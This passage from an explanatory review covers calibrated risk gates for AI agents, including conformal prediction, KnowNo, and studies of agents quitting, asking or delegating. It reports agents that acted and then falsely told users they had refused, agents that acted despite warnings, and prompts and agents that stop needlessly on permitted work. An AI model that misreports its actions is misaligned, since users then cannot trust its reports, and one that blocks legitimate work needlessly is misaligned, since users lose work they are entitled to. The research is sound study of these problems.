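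A completed level earns 100% if the agent needs as many actions as people playing for the first time, up to 115% if it needs fewer, and less than 100% if it needs more (*VISTA*, 2026). An unfinished level earns nothing. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. On July 24, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a verified score of 30.2% for that model, then the highest. The previous record was 7.8%, by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder.

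Systems built around a model have done much better on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 100% for Tycho, which can write a program that simulates the game's rules, try to falsify it, and plan with it. Another entry, Retrodict, must show that a proposed rule explains everything recorded so far before it takes another action. Because developers can study the public games in advance, these scores are weaker evidence of how a system handles unfamiliar rules than scores on the private games would be.

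Some of the difficulty also comes from visual perception. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being told the rules. The text versions were inexact because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

An agent can get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without predicting what a key does before first pressing it. Suppose a key could move a block in any of four directions. Before the first press, the best forecast is 25% for each direction. After one press, it may be close to 100% for one of them. Both forecasts can be calibrated, and the benchmark rewards getting from the first to the second in few presses. The human players who set the standard also had to press keys to learn their effects, so an agent could guess wrong about every key and still match them. An agent can't test a deletion first when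 there are no backups, so it has to act on its first forecast.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that taking fewer actions also reduces exposure to hazards. But its score counts a disastrous action the same as a harmless one, except for any extra actions needed to recover. Some disasters on a server can't be undone, so there may be no recovery actions to count.

AutumnBench, introduced in 2025, tests more directly what an agent has learned. The agent first explores a small grid world with no goal or reward. It then takes a separate test in a related world, where it has to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, plan actions, or notice that a rule has changed. In the first study, 517 people did better than three leading models of the time. The test for a changed rule covers a kind of novelty that most other benchmarks leave out. Like ARC-AGI-3, though, AutumnBench lets the agent explore before it has to be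 right.

### What a test of calibrated consequence prediction would need

| Work | What the agent or model predicts | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Next observation | Grades from a judge; share of predictions correct |
| Long and colleagues | Next observation and lasting changes | Grades from a judge; success on replay |
| Che and colleagues | Next observation | Share of predictions correct |
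| Song and Cai | Current state | Share of beliefs correct; task success |
| Okcu and colleagues | Current state and effects of moves | Share of reports correct; entropy |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | No stated prediction | Number of actions |

None of these measures captures calibration. The closest result comes from Okcu and colleagues, who compared the model's reports before and after it settled on an action. Its average uncertainty fell from 0.39 to 0.34 bits while its accuracy stayed at 83%, but this doesn't show that its calibration got worse, because it may have been too unsure to begin with. The simulated-home tests in the previous section did measure calibration, but their questions about single actions were about what the last action had already changed.

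To test foresight, a benchmark would have the agent state probabilities for a list of possible changes before the action runs. The tester would then execute the action from a saved state and compare the whole system before and after, including other services and the backups. Suppose an agent gives a 99% chance that a deletion removes test data, 2% that it removes live data and 1% that it removes the backups, and all three disappear. The average Brier score is

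(0.01² + 0.98² + 0.99²) / 3 ≈ 0.65

even if the agent predicted the command's printed output perfectly. The list would also need an entry for "anything else".

The choice of test actions matters as much as the scoring. Most commands do no damage, so the results need a comparison with the base rate. The test should include silent changes and actions that do nothing. Some commands should come from agents pursuing a goal, since planners favour actions whose risks they underestimate. Wang and colleagues recommend rechecking a world model's confidence whenever the agent's way of choosing actions changes, and withholding some rules and failures from the system that generates the training data. They also want the confidence to depend on the action and on how far ahead the model is predicting.

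Scoring an agent's first attempt separately from its attempts after exploration would keep fast learning from hiding poor initial predictions. Testing it in pairs of environments that look identical but follow different rules would also do this. One such pair is Railway's interface before and after it introduced the 48-hour window. An agent that can't tell which version it faces should spread its probability over both results, and one that can read the current documentation should predict more accurately.

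Testing for rare harms would still take many runs. If an agent predicts that each command in a group has a 1% chance of destroying data, 300 independent runs without data loss show only that the average risk is probably below about 1%. Simulated servers make that many runs practical, but tests on them can detect only the kinds of damage that their builders included.

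## Setting the threshold for acting, asking or stopping

A gate needs a threshold as well as an estimate, and the right threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose an action brings a benefit b and has a probability p of causing harm that costs c. Its expected value is

b − p · c

Stopping is worth 0, so the agent should act only if the expected harm, p · c, is less than the benefit, b. If a deletion saves an hour of work and losing live data would do 1,000 times as much harm as that hour is worth, the agent should delete only if the probability of losing live data, p, is below 0.1%.

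A limit this low leaves little room for error. If actions rated at 0.1% in fact cause harm 2% of the time, each one loses 19 on average:

1 − 0.02 · 1,000 = −19

The estimate is off by only 1.9 percentage points. On a calibration test, that would be an ECE of 0.019, lower than almost every language model score in the earlier tests. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a gate is safe when harm is this severe. Checking the limit directly would take about 3,000 independent runs without harm, ten times as many as a 1% limit would need.

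### When to ask a person

Suppose that asking a person costs k, and that the person approves every harmless action and blocks every harmful one. Asking is then worth

(1 − p) · b − k

Asking is better than acting if p is above k/(c − b), and better than stopping if p is below 1 − k/b. If k, the penalty for asking, is 0.1 in the deletion example, the agent should act below a risk of about 0.01%, ask between 0.01% and 90%, and stop above 90%. The risk limit for acting is ten times lower than it would be if the agent had no one to ask.

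The range of risk in which the agent should ask shrinks quickly if the person makes mistakes. If the person approves one in 20 harmful actions, asking is worthwhile only up to a risk of about 1.8%, and above that the agent should stop without asking. The limit for acting without asking stays close to 0.01%.

All these limits assume that p is accurate. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds even when a model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though it needs a different assumption.

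### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. If an engineer wants the set to contain a command's true outcome at least 80% of the time, the allowed error rate ε is 0.2.

1. The engineer collects N = 9 past commands and looks up the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The nine values are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.10.
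2. Each command's score is 1 minus that probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. A high score means that the outcome surprised the model.
3. The engineer computes k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 10 · 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is q = 0.60.
4. For a new command, the set includes every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q = 0.40.

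If the model gives a new deletion a 55% chance of removing only test data, a 42% chance of removing live data and a 3% chance of failing, the set contains the first two outcomes. The gate refers the deletion to a person because removing live data is harmful. If the probabilities were 90%, 7% and 3%, the set would contain only the first outcome, and the gate would let the deletion proceed.

The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. Independent cases from one unchanging source meet this condition. When the cases are exchangeable, the new command's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the nine old scores. It has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the true outcome. A poor model produces larger sets, and so leads to more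 questions, but the sets still contain the true outcome with the same probability.

A gate for serious harm needs a much smaller ε. If ε = 0.1% and the engineer has fewer than 999 past cases, k is larger than N, so the prediction set has to include every possible outcome.

The 80% is also an average, both over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn and over commands. With only nine calibration cases, about one engineer in 20 would end up with a threshold that covers less than 57% of new commands. And if 80% of commands are edits and 20% are deletions, the prediction sets could be right for every edit and wrong for every deletion. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to groups of models that debate an answer, warns that the method does not guarantee safety for a single case or a subgroup.

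### What breaks in a new setting

Suppose the agent moves to a company where half of the commands affect shared volumes, and the model assigns a probability below 40% to the true outcome of each of these commands. The sets now contain the true outcome at most 50% of the time. The engineer could not detect this from the calculation, because q depends only on the old scores. The counting argument fails because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

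A planner can break exchangeability even in the old setting, because it tends to select plans whose risk the model underestimates. Recalibrating would restore the guarantee, but it requires outcomes from the new setting or from plans the planner selected.

### KnowNo and later robot planners

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it should ask which one to use.

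A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option has a letter, and its score is the probability the model gives that letter. If the conformal set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks from the set, or halts the robot if the right step is not there. Calibration includes cases where the fifth option was correct, so if the model gives that option too little probability, the threshold for inclusion falls and the sets grow.

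The steps of one task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and score each task by its worst step. If the model assigned probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.45 to the correct steps, the task's score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. A threshold low enough for the worst step also works for the others, so the robot can use one threshold throughout. The guarantee then covers the whole task without multiplying the steps' probabilities.

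The researchers used 400 calibration examples, which took up to four hours to label. They tightened the threshold so that 99% of calibration sets of that size would reach the target. The table shows results on real robots with the language model PaLM 2. The comparison method adds options until their combined probability passes a fixed level, which the researchers tuned to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

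| Task | Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Fixed total | | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Fixed total | | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its target for correct plans on both tasks, but it often asked for help. In the kitchen, the robot's first choice was wrong in about 38% of trials and it asked in 67%, so in at least 29% of trials it asked about a choice it would have got right. Some of those choices would have been lucky guesses about an ambiguous instruction. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters regardless of content, the rate of correct plans was still 87%, but the share of cases in which it asked for help rose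 to 86%.

The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the plan will work, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers correctly. For a server agent, the main uncertainty is whether the plan will work as expected.

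Later systems extend the method or reduce how often robots need human help. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) builds a separate prediction set for each robot in a team. An uncertain robot first has the team choose again in a different order, and asks a person only if that fails. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller sets. Both methods still assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, although Wang and colleagues note that a more cautious version of theirs could cover distributions close to the original.

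*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) comes closest to a rule that decides whether to act based on predicted consequences. The robot samples ten possible action sequences, and a world model from the Dreamer family predicts what each would lead to. One language model describes the predicted results in words, and another gives each description a probability of matching the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction then uses these probabilities to select a set of options. If the set contains only one action sequence, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant, and if it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over the controls.

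With 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases, the method generally reached its 85% coverage target. When the robot sorted cups, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the request. When the robot inserted blocks, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken question as one step of intervention, which favours their method.

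Their guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do, so it does not cover errors in the world model. Berger and colleagues observed rollouts in this family of models drifting back toward familiar states. The description of such a rollout could be clear and match the instruction but still be wrong.

*CORA* (2026) applies a related method, conformal risk control, to agents that operate a phone. A separate model estimates the risk of each proposed action before it runs, and the calibration limits how often harmful actions go ahead. In the basic form of the method, the engineer takes n past actions with known results and picks the highest threshold at which

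(harmful actions let through) + 1 ≤ ε · (n + 1)

With 200 past actions and ε = 2%, the right-hand side is 4.02, so the threshold can let through at most three harmful actions. *CORA* reports that its gate met the target on held-out test data. Those data resemble the calibration data by design, so the result confirms that the method works when its assumption holds, but not that it works on an unfamiliar phone app.

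### Correcting for a known shift

If an engineer knows how the new cases differ from the old ones, weighting the old cases can correct for the difference. Suppose an agent used to delete volumes in 10% of its actions and edit files in the other 90%. Of 1,000 recorded actions, 100 were deletions, and 5 of those did harm, while no edit did. The risk per action was 0.5%. A new version of the agent will delete volumes in 50% of its actions. Each recorded deletion now gets a weight of

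new probability / old probability = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

The five harmful deletions count as 25, which gives an estimated risk of 2.5% for the new version.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to decide how far an agent may depart from a policy known to be safe. An agent usually can't predict how the world will respond, but its developer can compute how likely the safe version and the new version of the agent are to choose each action. The method divides the new version's probability by the safe version's and caps this ratio at β. The agent behaves like the safe version when β is near zero and like the new one when β is large. Weighted data from the safe version determine how high β can go.

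Prinster and colleagues start from cautious values of β and move toward bolder ones, and every value along the way must meet the limit. Estimating the risk of every candidate and deploying the boldest one that looks safe would cause the same selection problem as picking the best of 100 plans. They tested the method on medical questions, on choosing which data to collect, and on designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, moderate caution even improved the results, because the agent wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work.

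Weighting can't supply evidence about actions that the old version never took. If the safe agent never deleted a volume, calculating the weight for deletions means dividing by zero, and the records contain no deletions to apply it to. The method also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it would not have accounted for Railway's new deletion rules. It doesn't correct for unrecorded checks like those behind the earlier deletion logs either, so it would predict the engineers' low rate of harm for an agent that doesn't check.

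When an agent keeps learning, its past results influence which actions it takes next and therefore which data it collects. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that weighting each case separately does not explicitly account for this dependence. Prinster and colleagues do extend their guarantee to repeated rounds of learning, under additional assumptions about how stable the calibration is.

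### Adjusting the threshold after each result

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop exchangeability altogether. They adjust the decision rule after every step according to what happened. For a gate, let λ be the highest estimated risk at which an action may proceed. After each step, the gate replaces λ with

λ + η · (ε − ℓ)

where ε is the rate of harm that the user accepts, ℓ is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it did not, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With ε = 1% and η = 0.01, a harmful step lowers λ by 0.99 percentage points, and a harmless step raises it by 0.01.

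Lekeufack and colleagues prove that the average harm over the first t steps is at most

ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe) / η + K] / t

where λ₁ is the starting threshold, λ_safe is a threshold strict enough to be safe, and K is the number of steps the system needs to become safe once it reaches that threshold. The proof works for any sequence of events and for any predictor, however bad. It does require that a safe threshold exists. For a gate that can block everything, λ_safe is 0 and K is 1. If it starts at λ₁ = 5%, the limit is 1% + 6/t. After 10,000 steps that is 1.06%, but after 100 steps it is 7%, which allows seven harmful actions.

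The method therefore suits small, frequent errors. It also relaxes the threshold after every harmless step, so a long quiet period makes the gate more permissive until something goes wrong. If a single harmful action can destroy a company's data, the correction comes too late. (A later section covers limits on such harm based on Bayesian hypotheses.)

The gate also needs feedback on whether each action did harm. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), which uses a similar method to control robots, calls this feedback a tacit assumption. A blocked action does no harm, so its outcome is already known. But if an agent deletes a backup and nobody notices for a month, the gate records the step as harmless and raises λ.

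Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot crossing a busy plaza, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The program adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, with a target distance of two metres. At the three higher settings of η, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the lowest setting, it adapted too slowly and hit someone. A planner that avoided conformal sets of predicted positions took 25 to 27 seconds and also had collisions, some because the robot stopped and pedestrians walked into it.

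Even in the runs without collisions, the robot came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone. The two-metre target applied to the average distance, and the method does not limit how close the robot comes at any moment. The results come from a single scene, so they do not show which η would be safe elsewhere.

### Following a world model only when its advantage exceeds its error

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, apply conformal calibration to an agent that has a default action and a world model that suggests a different one. The agent follows the suggestion only if

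S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the predicted advantage over the default action, B is a bound on the world model's error in that comparison, and ξ allows for the limited number of simulated runs behind S. If S is 0.30, B is 0.22 and ξ is 0.05, the margin is 0.03 and the agent follows the suggestion. If B were 0.28, the agent would keep its default action, and the suggestion would go on a list of promising ideas that need real tests.

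This resembles MOPO's penalty, except that the user doesn't set its size by hand. Zhu and colleagues calculate B from n past comparisons with known results. For each comparison, they subtract a rough uncertainty score u, such as one based on disagreement between samples, from the actual error e in the predicted advantage. They sort these differences in ascending order and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed error rate. B is that value plus the new case's u, or zero if the sum is negative. If the comparisons are exchangeable, the error exceeds B in at most a fraction α of cases.

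The bound has to apply to a particular comparison between actions because a world model's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether it ranks them correctly. Suppose the default action succeeds 50% of the time and the alternative 49.5%. A model that predicts 50.5% for the alternative is off by one percentage point and ranks the worse action higher. Another model could get every detail of the next screen wrong and still rank the actions correctly, if none of those details affects the result.

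### Why past failures do not show what to fix

When an agent follows a world model and fails, the fault may lie in the model's predictions or in the rule that chose the action. Zhu and colleagues prove that records of the agent's own behaviour can't always separate the two, however long they are. A version of their construction has an agent trying to get past a login error in one of three ways:

- retrying the old key, which never works;
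- requesting a new key, which works with an unknown probability r;
- restarting the service, which always works.

The world model predicts that all three will fail. The decision rule compares only the first two and breaks ties by retrying the old key, so the agent retries every time and always fails. If success is worth 1, the agent gets 1 less than it would by restarting.

With a correct world model, the same rule would request a new key and gain r on average. The model accounts for r of the loss, and the rule accounts for the other 1 − r because it never evaluates restarting. The loss is due entirely to the model if r is 1 and entirely to the rule if r is 0, but the logs in both cases contain only the same failed retries. The best possible estimate splits the loss evenly, which can be wrong by half the total.

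The world model in this example perfectly predicts the results of the only action the agent ever takes. An engineer who checked its predictions against the logs would find no errors and might conclude that the rule needs fixing. Requesting a new key several times would settle the question. But when the untested action is an irreversible deletion, the experiment has to be run on a copy of the system.

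### Tests of Dual-Frontier

Zhu and colleagues first tested the gate in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, where they could calculate the true result of every choice. Across 11,520 requests, accepting every suggestion with a positive predicted advantage led to harmful choices in 5.10% of cases. The gate reduced this to 0.30%. A stricter version of the gate sometimes rejected every suggestion when there was little evidence for calibration.

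They then tested two small language models on three sets of tool-use tasks, in which the model has to write a correct call to a program. Qwen-AgentWorld, the language world model described earlier, suggested a revised call and predicted its effect. The table shows the average success rates.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow the world model | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always follow it | 50.8% | 50.7% |
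| Follow it when its samples agree | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Dual-Frontier | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Taken at face value, the world model makes agents worse if they always trust it and much better if they trust it selectively. But the figures don't fit the procedure that Zhu and colleagues describe, in which every rule chooses between the same original call and the same revised call. On one set of tasks, BFCL v4, always using Llama's revised calls gave a success rate of 22.5%. Dual-Frontier used the revised call in 55.6% of cases and the original in the other 44.4%. Even if all those originals were correct, its success rate could not be above

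22.5% + 44.4% = 66.9%

The reported rate is 78.1%. The figures for Qwen3-8B on the same tool-use tasks have the same problem. Either the rules did not all use the same revisions or some of the numbers are wrong, so these results are weak evidence for the method. The proofs and the tests in artificial worlds don't depend on the tool-use results.

### The risk among the actions that go ahead

The guarantee for Dual-Frontier limits the share of all requests in which the gate admits a suggestion that is no better than the default action. The cost rule instead requires the risk among the actions that the gate admits. If the guarantee allows wrong admissions in 5% of requests, the gate may wrongly admit up to 50 suggestions in 1,000 requests. If it admits only 50 in total, all of them could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

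In general, if the gate admits a share s of all requests and the guarantee allows a share a to be wrongly admitted, then

risk among admitted actions ≤ a / s

With a = 5%, the limit is 10% if the gate admits half of all requests and 100% if it admits 5%. The limit is least useful when the gate admits few actions, which is likely in unfamiliar settings. Conformal risk control has the same weakness if it counts harm as a share of all proposed actions.

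If a gate admits 5% of requests, an engineer would have to set the allowed share at 0.005% of all requests to meet the 0.1% limit from the deletion example. The formula for k then requires at least 19,999 past cases with known outcomes, all exchangeable with the new ones. The engineer could instead fix the gate first and test only actions it admits, which would take about 3,000 independent admitted actions without harm. Those actions would also have to come from the setting where the agent will work.

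## What happens when agents may ask, decline or stop

KnowNo's robot asks for help when a calibrated rule requires it. Developers can also leave that decision to the agent by letting it quit, ask a question or hand the task to someone else. The agent then has to recognise when it knows too little to act. A useful experiment measures both the harm it does by stopping too rarely and the work it leaves undone by stopping too often.

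### Permission to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a simulation of tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. In each task the user means no harm but leaves out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith access to the house without saying which one.

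Each model worked under three prompts. The first gave no option to quit, and the second mentioned that the agent could quit at any time. The third and strictest required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. The table compares the first and third prompts for five of the models, on scales from 0 to 3 where higher is better.

| Model | Safety, no option | Safety, strict prompt | Helpfulness, no option | Helpfulness, strict prompt | Tasks quit, strict prompt |
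|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1% |

The strict prompt raised safety by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03 on average across all 12 models. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 for the six proprietary models but rose by about 0.04 for the six open ones, which mostly ignored the instruction. Merely mentioning the option raised average safety by 0.17.

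A language model simulated the tool results of each action, and Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the models tested, rated how harmful and how helpful each run was. The scores therefore don't measure damage to a working system.

The choice of tasks also makes quitting seem to reduce helpfulness very little. All the tasks were risky and incomplete, so quitting was seldom a mistake, and most models had low helpfulness scores to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway. The experiment didn't test how much ordinary work the same prompt would stop. An agent that followed the prompt literally would have to rule out all negative consequences, so it could hardly run any command.

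### Tasks in matched pairs

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures needless stopping, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one version of each task and refuse or ask on the other. The two versions differ by one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right. The tools were real programs in a test environment, so software could record whether the agent had changed anything. GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent's final message was a refusal or a request for clarification.

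On average, the 17 models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the tasks where they should not. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%, the two highest scores. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and abstained correctly on 65.4% of the others, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. A company would therefore prefer Gemini if it worried more about needless stops than about harm, and Opus if the reverse were true.

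Under the cost rule, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse. The models were no more cautious on tasks that would have changed something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and on 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for a report.

Seven models also cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it acted anyway and then told the user that it had refused. On tasks where the problem became visible only during the work, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool's output in 74% of the failures. It went ahead anyway, so better information would not have prevented those failures.

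### Handing a problem to a stronger system

An agent could estimate its chance of completing a task and, if that chance is low, pass the task on before starting. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo2 families to choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger system. The questions came from mathematics and science, so a wrong choice could only lead to a wrong answer or wasted computing time.

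The researchers sampled five answers to each question to find out which questions a model could solve. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one answer was right. Science questions were multiple choice, so a model could guess correctly, and the researchers required at least three right answers. They repeated the sampling after training because training can change which questions a model can solve.

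After being trained to output only the correct choice, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance on mathematics and 20% on science. Reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for the correct choice and −1 for the wrong one, preserved about 100%. It also produced the best choices in most comparisons, with larger gains on mathematics than on science.

The overall rate of delegation is a poor test of whether a model delegates the right questions. After training on a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and was able to solve 81.8%. The rates almost match, but only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, compared with 81.8% if it had always chosen to solve. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of the choices were correct.

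The reward treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so the model should try to solve a problem whenever its chance of success is above 50%, the same threshold as for the $1 contracts. For a server command that could destroy data, the threshold would have to be far higher, so a developer would need to train the model with a much larger penalty for acting wrongly.

### Asking what the user meant

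Delegation doesn't help if the request is incomplete. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, removed details from half the tasks in a simulated online shop and in ALFWorld, the text-based household game. A request might become "put a mug somewhere". At each step, the agent rated how incomplete the request was from 0 to 1 and had to ask for clarification at 0.5 or above. An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version and continued.

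The study covered GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. It scored their questions by precision, the share of clarification requests that were justified, and recall, the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Rating the request separately raised F1 by about 0.28 over prompting only for confidence in the next action. Average F1 was still only 0.68 in the household game and 0.46 in the shop. An agent that asked every time would have an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The method therefore scored about the same as constant asking in the household game and much worse in the shop, though constant asking would also interrupt the user on every complete request.

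The same rating also meant different things in different models. In the household game with the threshold at 0.5, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions were justified, but it asked on only 48% of the incomplete tasks. At 0.75, it asked on 4% of them, while DeepSeek asked on 98%, and 80% of DeepSeek's questions were justified. A developer who changes the model therefore has to set the threshold again, using tasks known to be complete or incomplete.

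GPT-5.1 was overconfident about its actions under all three prompts that Matsnev compared, on these two benchmarks and three others. Its expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Agents also completed slightly fewer tasks when they reported more about their uncertainty. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, they completed 28.6% when they only stated their confidence, 27.8% when their earlier statements stayed in the history, and 27.0% when they also rated the request.

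Matsnev attributes the decline to divided effort. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then only briefly about its action. But each model attempted only 100 tasks per benchmark with each prompt, so differences of about one point could be due to chance.

### Giving the agent probabilities and costs

In the contracts experiment, models acted roughly in line with their estimates, but the estimates were too high. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) first correct a model's estimates, then put the probabilities and costs in the agent's prompt so it can work out whether to act or gather more information.

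They began with a game in which one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can choose a box or check one first, and each check multiplies the prize by γ. Suppose the likeliest box has a 60% chance of holding the prize. If γ is 0.5, the agent should choose that box at once, because any check leaves a prize of at most 0.5. If γ is 0.9 and the other boxes have chances of 30% and 10%, checking the likeliest box first is worth

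0.9 · (0.6 + 0.4 · 0.9) = 0.864

on average, compared with 0.6 for choosing it immediately.

Qwen3-8B followed the researchers' rule in 23% of games when it wasn't given the probabilities and in 94% when it was. Its average reward rose from 0.48 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 from always following the rule. With its reasoning turned off, the model followed the rule in 20% of games even when it had the probabilities. Some of the improvement was inevitable, since an agent without the probabilities can't base a decision on them.

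The rule is also not always the best policy. Under it, the agent checks whenever the most likely box has a probability below γ. With chances of 50%, 25% and 25% and a γ of 0.6, choosing at once earns 0.50, while checking first earns at most 0.48.

The gains were much smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B answered factual questions and could give up some reward to look something up. Fitting a correction to questions with known answers reduced the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.029. Using the corrected probabilities raised its average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

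In the other task, the agent wrote code to read a data file whose format it had to guess from the file's name. It could test the format before running the code, but testing reduced its reward. After reinforcement learning, agents given the probabilities earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for those without them, but answered correctly slightly less often (99.1% versus 99.7%). The probabilities changed the agent's behaviour more than its reward. The agent trained without them always tested first, however large the penalty for testing, while the agent trained with them sometimes ran the code straight away when the penalty for a failed attempt was small.

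Both corrections depended on past cases of the same kind. Ding and colleagues trained a small model on 1,400 files to predict a file's format from its name. An agent on an unfamiliar server would have no such collection of files.

### Committing to unpredictable outcomes

Looking something up can't help when the outcome is a matter of chance. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. A model could answer with a probability, search the web for information up to the present, or decline because nobody could know. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment.

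| Evidence shown | Models answered |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

A separate experiment on 24 events tested whether the information in the panel caused the increase. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel of real data and 37.6% with a full one. Aggarwal then replaced every number in the full panel with figures from another date, adjusted to be consistent with each other, and the models answered 36.8% of the time. The difference between the two full panels was within the noise, so the models seem to have responded to the appearance of the evidence more than to its content.

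The models could judge the questions correctly when asked, but they often answered unpredictable ones when nothing prompted them to make that judgement first. When told to classify each question before acting, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time at the fullest level of evidence. Across the bare and full-panel conditions, they then answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had called unpredictable. This instruction cut the rate of answering with a full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, with no measurable loss on questions that could be answered from the panel. An equally long instruction to be thorough cut the rate only to 47.6%.

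Counting every answer as a commitment makes the problem look larger than it is, because a model that answers "52%" has given a sensible forecast for a coin flip. If only answers at least 15 percentage points away from 50% count, the commitment rate with a full panel is 7.5%. The answers were still worse forecasts than always stating 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.25. Their AUROC was 0.35, so the models tended to give a price rise a higher probability when the price did not rise than when it did.

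In the experiment with invented data, most of the increase came from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 4% of the time with the short panel, 63% with the full real panel and 71% when only the technical indicators were false. Four other models never answered, although one of them mostly produced unreadable output, and three more answered nearly every time, whatever data they were given.

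Aggarwal then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. It never committed to an answer on the original 40 market questions, and it still answered every question that the data could settle. This success depended on the format of the reply, which a developer who tested only one format would not have discovered. When the format left no room for reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. One run with a slightly smaller training set gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather.

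### Published error rates of deployed checks

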